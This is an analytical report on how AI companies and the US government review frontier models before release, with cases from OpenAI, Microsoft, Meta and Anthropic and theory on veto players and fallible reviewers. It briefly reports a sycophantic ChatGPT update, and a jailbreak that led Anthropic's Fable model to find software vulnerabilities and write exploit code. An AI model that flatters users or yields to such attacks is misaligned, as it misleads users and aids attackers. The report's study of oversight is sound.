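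The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI had intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could withdraw the update within days because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers. Being able to do so makes it more reasonable to launch an update and watch the results, although a rollback can't undo the advice that the model has already given.

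Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that review was too slow or that a deadline forced the decision. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made their work part of the launch process. OpenAI could have delayed the launch briefly while those researchers tested the model. That would probably have been better than ignoring the testers' doubts or blocking the launch indefinitely over a vague feeling.

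The testers' unease is easier to credit in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how often testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. If they feel uneasy before every launch, their unease carries little information, but if it is rare, the company had a strong reason to wait. Recording testers' doubts and comparing them with what happened after each launch would help OpenAI learn how much weight to give them.

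OpenAI committed to explicitly approving a model's behavior before each launch and to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and unwanted personality traits as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, offer an optional trial phase for users who want to give early feedback, and announce even subtle updates. These changes address the actual mistake, but they also add an approval to every update, and OpenAI did not say who gives it or how long that person has to decide.

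### Bing in India: a launch without the joint board

The sycophantic update at least went through the normal process. Microsoft bypassed a required review altogether when it tested GPT-4 in India in 2022.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board for such cases. In a 2023 description of its safety practices, Microsoft said the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment in a product. They had used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

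Some users in India used the model during a test in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, before the board had approved its use in that country. In February 2023, the Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months earlier, and that one had complained about it in November 2022.

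In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, telling the Times that its tests in India did not involve GPT-4. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* presented the claim as a sign of how thin the public allegations against OpenAI were, but it turned out to be largely right. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* describes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which found that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. Microsoft later confirmed that the tests did involve GPT-4.

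OpenAI's directors learned about the test by accident. Tasha McCauley, then a board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the CEO, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton told the New Yorker that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, says that Altman also told the board in winter 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one.

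These accounts don't establish whether slow review led Microsoft to skip the board. None gives the board's usual turnaround time or reports whether Microsoft asked for approval and grew tired of waiting. There are signs of commercial hurry. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, based on a Wall Street Journal report, describes OpenAI warning Microsoft about the risks of building a Bing chatbot on the unreleased model. But that warning concerned the wider project and does little to explain why Microsoft did not go to the board before the test in India.

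Microsoft had the model and controlled Bing, so the board could block the test only if Microsoft submitted it for approval. As a safeguard, engineers could set up the servers so that a new model cannot reach any user until the board's approval is on file.

The episode also shows that it can be unclear whether a small test counts as a release. A product team may sincerely believe that testing a model on a limited group in one country is research, even though the people in that group are using a released product. OpenAI's A/B tests raise a similar question, although OpenAI runs its safety checks before them. A review rule therefore needs to specify how many outside users, if any, can try a model before approval.

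### When someone says that no review is needed

A company can also avoid a review by classifying a model as exempt. The best-known allegation that a company did this is against OpenAI. It came out in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit over whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Musk's lawyer also accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely telling others that it did not need one, according to the Piedmont Exedra. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's side, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

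These allegations call for some caution because Musk owns a competing AI company and Schizer was giving his opinion on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. But Musk's case was about OpenAI's mission and structure, so his defeat does not show that Murati's account was wrong.

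If her account is right, one executive told a colleague that a lawyer had given approval, the colleague had no document to check, and the speed of review had little to do with the problem. A sign-off that the lawyer had recorded in her own name would have settled the matter in minutes. OpenAI's current framework partly addresses this by leaving unclear cases to the Safety Advisory Group.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, also testified at the trial on May 12 that the committee has formal authority to delay releases and has used it, according to The New Guard. Outsiders can easily miss such delays because they see a model only when the company announces it. Leaks, lawsuits and public failures expose shortcuts in review, so a list of known episodes probably makes review look weaker than it is.

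### Meta: a review too large for people to do

Meta had a different reason to cut back human review. It has to examine an enormous number of product changes, most of them far smaller than a new AI model. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced a $5 billion penalty against the company, then called Facebook, for mishandling users' personal data. The settlement also required the company to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it. Meta's reviewers later began examining other risks too, including harm to children and the spread of violent or false content.

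On May 31, 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, people had done nearly all of these assessments, and a product team could not launch a change without their approval. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies risks and sets requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, such as those that involve new risks or whose teams ask for more advice.

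Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive told NPR that launching more products with less scrutiny would create higher risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, saw some room for automation but warned that product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that companies do not mainly judge them on privacy. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization, and Business Insider reported that the company was relying more on automated checks.

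Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of the burden of review leading to a shortcut. A small change to a button should not wait in the same queue as a new way for adults to contact teenagers, because reviewing the button leaves less time to review the contact feature. Reviewers were short of time because there were so many launches, not because of a single launch date, and asking for more time on each launch would have made the queue longer.

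The danger lies in how Meta sorts changes, so the 90% figure alone is a poor measure of it. If nine in ten changes are trivial, automating their review could make the review of the rest more careful. But product teams fill in the questionnaire, and a team in a hurry to launch can skip human review by giving an answer that makes its project sound routine. Meta's audits could catch this if auditors take a random sample of approved projects and examine the projects themselves, instead of checking only whether the software reached the right decision from the team's answers.

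## US government review of frontier models in 2026

OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta could shorten or skip reviews because they largely ran the reviews themselves. In 2026 the US government became a reviewer too, and a government reviewer is harder to bypass. On June 2 President Trump signed an order for voluntary testing of the most capable models before release. Within six weeks his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another. In September it tried to settle which country's testers should go first.

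### Executive Order 14409 and its 30 days

The order grew out of alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities became public in April. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked draft that would have let companies give the government access up to 90 days before a model's wider release. The White House invited the leaders of five companies to a signing ceremony on May 21 but canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, Lawfare reported. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) attributed the delay to fears of losing ground to China. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the draft and OpenAI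 supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The signed version cut the window to 30 days, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) noted, and also changed the date from which it is counted. The draft counted back from wider release. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), counts back from the day a company plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. A company that used the whole process would give the government up to 30 days, then let selected partners in, and only then release the model to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage lasts, so the total wait could easily exceed 30 days.

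The process applies to any "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. The director must consult three officials: the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House; the president's assistant for science and technology; and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security. Other defense officials can take part as appropriate. Because the decision is the director's alone, none of the others can hold up a designation by refusing to agree. But designation only brings a model into the process, and the order names nobody to decide that testing is finished or that a model is safe enough. And because the benchmark measures cyber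 capabilities, a model dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology would not meet the definition.

The order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the science assistant and the Commerce Department. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model will qualify, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners.

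That part of the order does not authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, then, a company can decline to take part, or it can release its model on day 31 without waiting for a response, even while the testers are still working.

However, the clause limits only how people may read one section of the order, and a later section preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. Just Security argued that the administration could not create a permit system without using an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to do so without either. That may be right about a general permit system, but ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop a particular model.

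### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

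At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit one.

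Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the officials who heard about the jailbreak had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. This makes the directive almost a pure serial veto, because someone outside the review stopped the product after the reviewers had finished and it was already on sale. Earlier consultation might have helped, but only if it had included the people with the power to stop the model.

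Anthropic tested the reported technique on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. It also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. This is only Anthropic's account, and the administration did not publish its own explanation. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding work. The directive therefore led to some extra protection, but without the government's evidence it is impossible to judge whether that justified removing Fable from the market for nearly three weeks.

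The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

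Anthropic also promised selected agencies expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards. It would provide staff to work alongside the testers. The June order had made such access voluntary, but Anthropic had now promised it in a settlement with a department that could take its product off the market again.

### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

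While Fable was still unavailable, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, on June 24 and reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. That amounts to a unanimity rule, which was especially hard to apply because nobody had published a list of the relevant parts.

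OpenAI began the preview on June 26. In its announcement, OpenAI described a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" and added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported a stricter process in which the government had to clear customers first. Under that process, a busy official could keep a customer out by not replying. If OpenAI only informed the government, officials could still object to a customer, but their silence would not keep the customer out.

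CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, the company announced that GPT-5.6 would launch publicly on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He was content with government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly.

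Thirteen days is short by most regulators' standards. But Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration quoted in Willison (2026), argues that it is expensive for an AI company, because labs have to recover their costs in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If that period lasts three months, the preview used up about a seventh of it, although OpenAI could still sell to the approved partners.

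On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". The official had a point legally, since no directive covered GPT-5.6. But OpenAI still waited, having just seen the government take a competitor's model off the market.

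This process leaves nobody clearly accountable. If GPT-5.6 had caused serious harm in August, OpenAI could have pointed to the government's approval, and the government could have pointed to OpenAI's decision. The published accounts describe meetings, tests and a message that the launch could go ahead, but they don't mention a recorded sign-off.

### Which agencies can stop a release

The bodies with the largest formal roles under the order are not the ones that have stopped or delayed releases.

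| Body | Role under the order | Reported action on a release, June–July 2026 | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, for the Defense Department | Designates covered models; helps design the framework | None | None in the order |
| Treasury | Helps design the framework | Its secretary held talks with OpenAI | None in the order |
| CISA, for Homeland Security | Helps design the framework; advises on designation | None | None in the order |
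| National Cyber Director | Advises on the framework and designation | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Informal: OpenAI complied |
| President's science assistant | Advises on the framework and designation | The White House science office joined the request to OpenAI | Informal: OpenAI complied |
| Commerce Department | Advises on the framework | Imposed and lifted export controls; CAISI tested both companies' models | Legal directive |

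The Commerce Department has only an advisory role in designing the framework, and the order does not list it among those the NSA must consult on designation. Yet it is the only agency that issued a binding order against a model. The NSA's director has the most clearly defined decision to make but has not publicly blocked anything.

The two White House offices get their power from what could follow a refusal. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* made this point about an earlier White House request to Anthropic, which the company could in theory have ignored. The government's leverage was the threat of damaging an already poor relationship. After June 12 the threat was more specific, because a company that refused the National Cyber Director had to consider whether the Commerce Department would act next. An office with no legal power over releases could therefore still make a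 company wait.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete and briefed companies the next day. It had no plans to publish the document, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that officials showed the framework to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they had to rely largely on memory. Without a copy, companies can't check their release plans against the text or consult it when they remember it differently.

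What is known about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". This is looser than the order, under which the NSA director is supposed to apply a measured threshold. The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A separate source familiar with the discussions said that it relies on companies wanting the US government's favor, which China does not care about.

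*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the exemption in its account of the August briefing. Chinese developers may well be out of reach, but the exemption does not depend on nationality. An American company could avoid this review by releasing a model's weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse.

Keeping the benchmarks secret is reasonable, because an adversary could learn from a published benchmark which attacks US testers look for, and companies could train their models to score just below the threshold. The order calls for classified benchmarking but does not require the framework itself to be secret. Publishing the framework's deadlines, decision-makers and appeal process would help an attacker very little.

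People in the industry told Semafor that firms that had not seen the framework might decline to take part because they knew too little about it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only tech companies know what is in it (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute predicted an approach "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's.

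The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered and who had seen it. No publication has been reported since, so companies that missed the briefings apparently still had no text to work from in early December. This gap has become more serious as launches have sped up. If Google DeepMind's four autumn releases had all been covered models and the government had used its full 30 days for each, testers would have been testing about two of them at any time. CAISI, which did the testing in June and July, has a budget of $15 million.

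### American testers first, British testers second

American and British government testers had often evaluated the same models before release, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Both also tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch. The British institute, founded in 2023, relies on companies to share models voluntarily because it has no power to demand them.

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), drawing on a Politico report, quotes a senior official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The Fable tests fit that description only if the Americans had finished before the British started. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic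 could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model.

The administration's reason was that it wanted US systems to be secure before American companies shared the models with partners. This concern is serious for a model that finds software flaws, because anyone who has it before the flaws are fixed has a head start on the defenders. But it justifies controlling who can use the model, and for what, more than it justifies making one set of testers wait for another. The White House could have let the British institute test under the same security terms as CAISI while Anthropic held the model back from foreign customers.

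Requiring reviews to run one after another can greatly lengthen testing. For Claude Opus 4.5, the British institute had eight days and CAISI had one week. Testing takes eight days if both start on the same day, but fifteen if the British institute has to wait for the US review to finish. If the US review takes the full 30 days allowed by the executive order, the two reviews in sequence take 38 days.

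However, companies often fix the launch date first, so a delay leaves the second tester with less time. Suppose a company allows ten days for outside testing. If the US and British governments test in parallel, both can have all ten days. If the US must go first and takes seven days, the British get three. If the US takes all ten, the British can't test the model before release, even though nobody has decided to exclude them.

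Repairs make the problem worse. Each time the British testers found a serious jailbreak and the company trained a new version to fix it, the Americans would, under a strict reading of the rule, have to test that version before the British could check whether the fix had worked. If the Americans were slow to answer, they would hold up both the release and the British review. The request that Politico reported came with no public deadline for the American tests.

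On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. According to a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), companies could again give the British government early access without getting into trouble with the White House. The change allows parallel testing but does not require it. It also rests on a newspaper report, not a published rule. Two days later, Conner still listed sharing models with foreign governments among the framework's open questions. A cautious company would probably call the White House before sending a model to London, and waiting for an answer would add another unscheduled delay.

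### What should replace informal approval

The national security case for early access is strong. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials worry about misuse by military and intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, and CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. A few weeks' notice gives US agencies time to find weaknesses in government, hospital and bank systems before attackers have the same tool. Government testers can also use classified information that a company's own reviewers lack.

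The administration wants to review frontier models without a licensing system. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. A voluntary scheme can adapt quickly and avoids years of rulemaking. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the time allowed may be too short to find the risks.

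Critics on both the right and the left reject the word "voluntary". Ball's *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes the system as involuntary licensing in which nobody knows what a company must do to get a license. He thinks even the administration does not know which safeguards would satisfy it for a model as capable as Mythos. If he is right, publishing the framework would help less than its critics hope, because the missing rules may not exist.

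The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries more about abuse of power. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes a scenario in which, before an election, the White House secretly approves the Republican Party as a trusted partner and refuses the Democrats. The paper accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but it calls for Congress to require disclosure, allow companies to go to court, and perhaps keep the right to overrule the president.

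The article also cites the Defense Department's legal fight with Anthropic, ongoing since February, as grounds for suspicion. The administration restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, which weakens the idea that it was simply punishing an enemy. But it sent OpenAI a request before launch and Anthropic an order after launch. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether the difference came from the models, the timing or the government's relationship with each company.

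Sexton's Third Way proposal would require every company to get an independent evaluation before releasing a frontier model in the United States, and would ban the sale of any model that failed. He argues that this would not give the government a new veto because it already has one. Despite its anger over Fable, Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, as long as it is set out in a statute with clear and fair procedures.

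Sexton considers two possible reviewers. The first, CAISI, is already part of the Commerce Department and could use classified information more easily than a private company, but he wants its budget raised to at least $100 million a year. He acknowledges that government agencies can be slow, and that giving one of them authority over releases could make political interference easier. The second is a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organization. Such auditors might be faster and more independent of the White House, but the labs would pay them, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

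The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, relies on private auditors. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before launch, whether a model should be blocked. The ordinary release decision therefore stays with the company, and the Commerce Secretary can still stop a model after everyone else has finished, although the Secretary would now have an auditor's report.

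His own proposal also has a gap. He wants decisions to block or release a model to be limited in time and reversible where possible, but he does not say how many days the reviewer should have or what happens after a missed deadline. That omission would matter more under a mandatory system. A company can in principle release a model on day 31 of a voluntary review, but if the law required approval, it would have to wait for as long as the agency took to answer.

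## What theory predicts when approvers are added

Sexton's proposal would add a legally required reviewer to those already inside the company. Political scientists and economists have studied how adding an approver affects decisions, mostly in legislatures and business projects. Political scientists model approvers who want different things, while economists model approvers who want the same thing but make mistakes. Both kinds of model are relevant to a release review, because reviewers can have different goals and can also make mistakes.

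### Why another veto cannot make agreement easier

The political scientist George Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo form what he calls the winset. If the winset is empty, the status quo stays in place.

Suppose reviewers have to agree on how widely to release a model, on a scale from 0 (no release, which is the status quo) to 100 (open to everyone without restrictions). Each reviewer has a favorite point and prefers whatever is closer to it. A security reviewer whose favorite is 20 will accept anything up to 40, because everything between 0 and 40 is closer to 20 than 0 is. A lawyer whose favorite is 50 will accept anything up to 100. If both have a veto, they can agree on any release up to 40.

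If a safety reviewer also has a veto, the range can shrink or stay the same, but it can't grow, because she can't bring back a release that the security reviewer has ruled out. If her favorite is 10, the limit falls from 40 to 20. If she opposes releasing the model in any form, no release is possible.

If her favorite is 35, she will accept anything up to 70, and her veto changes nothing. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A new veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones doesn't change what they can agree on, and his proof also covers decisions with several dimensions. Suppose the existing players all prefer a certain proposal to the status quo. On a map of the options, a line runs from the status quo to the proposal, and a second line crosses its midpoint at right angles. Everyone who prefers the proposal is on the proposal's side of the second line. A newcomer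 who stands between the existing players must also be on that side, so she prefers the proposal too.

Tsebelis's example is France under President François Mitterrand, who refused to sign ordinances that the right-wing majority wanted. The majority had to introduce the same measures as laws in parliament, where he had no veto. A president from the majority's side would have been absorbed, making his signature a formality.

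Absorption is probably rare in a release review, because companies choose specialists who care about different things. A lawyer worried about launch countries has different concerns from two engineers worried about theft, so she may well refuse a release that both engineers would accept. A second safety team whose standards fell between those of existing reviewers would be absorbed, though it would still take time to answer. The number of approvers alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to reach agreement. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, also considers the distance between veto players and the cohesion within each one. Two reviewers who are far apart can leave less room for agreement than six who think alike.

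The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. If a launch team that prefers 80 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the security reviewer and the lawyer, it will propose just under 40, the most the security reviewer will accept. If the security reviewer writes the plan, she will propose 20. Tsebelis (2002) points out in *Veto Players* that this advantage shrinks as the winset does. Once the safety reviewer has lowered the limit to 20, the launch team can't get more than that, even if it writes the proposal.

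Tsebelis takes no side on whether vetoes are good, because that depends on whether the status quo is good. An empty winset is the right result for a dangerous model but a bad one for a safe model. He also notes that "default outcome" would be a more accurate term than "status quo". Once a model launches, the default becomes that it stays available. If withdrawing it requires the same unanimous agreement as releasing it, any one approver can keep a dangerous model in use. A company that requires several approvals for a launch should therefore let one person order a withdrawal.

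Absences can create vetoes that nobody intended. Some parliaments require a majority of all members, not just of those who vote. Tsebelis calculates that if a third of the members are away, three quarters of those present must agree, and if half are away, everyone present must. On a release committee with this rule, a member who was too busy to vote would have the same effect as one who voted no.

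Removing vetoes can have a large effect. In 1987 European governments began to use qualified majority voting in their Council of Ministers, where they had usually decided by unanimity. Tsebelis credits the change with hundreds of pieces of legislation and the completion of the single market within five years. The governments also wanted a single market, so the voting rule probably explains only part of this progress.

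### Reviewers who share a goal but make mistakes

The theory fits release review badly in one respect. In its pure form, it assumes that everyone has complete information and a fixed favorite outcome, as Ganghof and Schulze explain in *Institutionen und Vetospieler*. But companies employ reviewers because the other people involved lack information. If the security reviewer at 20 was worried about theft and a new colleague shows her that the weights are well protected, she might move to 40 and accept anything up to 80. The new colleague made agreement easier by providing evidence, which she could also have done as an adviser.

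A veto can make it harder to share information, because a reviewer with a mild doubt must either block the release or sign as if she had none. An article for the World Economic Forum (2015) recommends unanimity with "constructive abstention", which lets members signal information against a proposal without vetoing it. Its laboratory experiments strongly supported the rule. A sign-off form could include a box for reviewers who have doubts but do not want to stop the release.

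In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compare two ways of arranging reviewers. They assume that reviewers have the same goal and differ only in judgment. In a hierarchy, every reviewer must approve a project. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so another reviewer can still approve a project that the first one rejects. A hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects than a polyarchy but accepts fewer bad ones.

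If each of two reviewers independently approves a project with probability p, a hierarchy, where both must approve, passes it with probability p². A polyarchy, where either can approve, passes it with probability p(2 − p). Suppose each reviewer approves 95% of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones. The hierarchy releases about 90% of safe models and 25% of dangerous ones. The polyarchy releases nearly all the safe models but also 75% of the dangerous ones.

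After one reviewer approves a model, a second opinion is worth having only if the company should hold the model back when the two reviewers disagree. If one finished model in twenty is dangerous, requiring both approvals is better when a dangerous release does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a safe release does good.

Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, thought the conditions favoring polyarchies were the more plausible ones. Their view is reasonable for investments, where a bad choice usually loses only the money invested and a good one can pay for many failures. It is much less convincing for an AI model that could help someone attack a power grid.

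Polyarchies can also arise without anyone designing them. If one licensed auditor refused a model and the company could take it to another, the auditors would form a polyarchy, however strict each one was. The AI industry is roughly a polyarchy of hierarchies, because each company has internal approvals but any one company can release a dangerous capability.

### An illustration with five reviewers

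Suppose a company has five reviewers who judge independently, and any one of them can block a release. Assume, using invented rates, that each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of safe models and misses half of dangerous ones. All five approve a safe model with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the group blocks 22.6% of safe models. The probability that all five miss the danger is 0.5⁵, so the group approves 3.1% of dangerous models.

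| Approvals required | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 22.6% | 3.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 1 of 5 | Almost none | 96.9% |

Letting the company override a single objection removes nine tenths of the wrongful refusals but releases six times as many dangerous models. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows when this is a bad trade. A committee should require more than a simple majority if releasing everything unscreened would do more harm than good and its members approve bad projects more often than they reject good ones. The reviewers in the invented example meet the second condition, since they approve half the dangerous models and refuse only one safe model in twenty.

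Each additional reviewer is worth less than the one before. If one model in twenty is dangerous, a second reviewer is worth adding only if a dangerous release does at least 3.6 times as much harm as a safe one does good. For a fifth reviewer, the ratio must be at least about 25. That threshold is easy to meet for a catastrophic risk, but not for the risk that a model will sometimes be rude.

The calculation also assumes that every reviewer could catch every danger, which is rarely true of specialists. If only the biosecurity expert can recognize that a model helps with a pathogen, the lawyer's signature does not reduce that risk. The company then relies on one expert who misses the danger half the time, while any of the five reviewers can still refuse a safe model. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, raises a similar concern about innovative business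 projects, warning that the gates may be "undesirably narrow" if technical, marketing and financial staff can each reject a project.

Other companies' decisions weaken the protection further. If three companies each have a comparable dangerous model and use five such reviewers, the chance that at least one releases its model is 9.1%.

### When everyone reads the same report

Reviewers are not independent if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose the safety team's tests fail to reveal the danger in 20% of dangerous models, and all five reviewers work only from the team's report. If the report does show the danger, each reviewer independently has a 62.5% chance of noticing it. Each reviewer then catches half of all dangerous models, but together the five miss 20.6%, compared with 3.1% for five fully independent reviewers who each catch half. Adding more reviewers of the same report cannot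 reduce the miss rate below 20%.

In the extreme case where all five reviewers always reach the same conclusion, they miss 50% of dangerous models and block 5% of safe ones, as one reviewer would.

Engineers have learned this from accidents. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean in 1982 and lost all four engines. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. The backup ran the same software and shut down too.

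Redundant parts can also fail together because the same people worked on them. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three engines without the seals that prevent leaks. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft over wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. In a release review, the equivalent would be two teams running their own tests, since having two people sign the same results gives much less protection.

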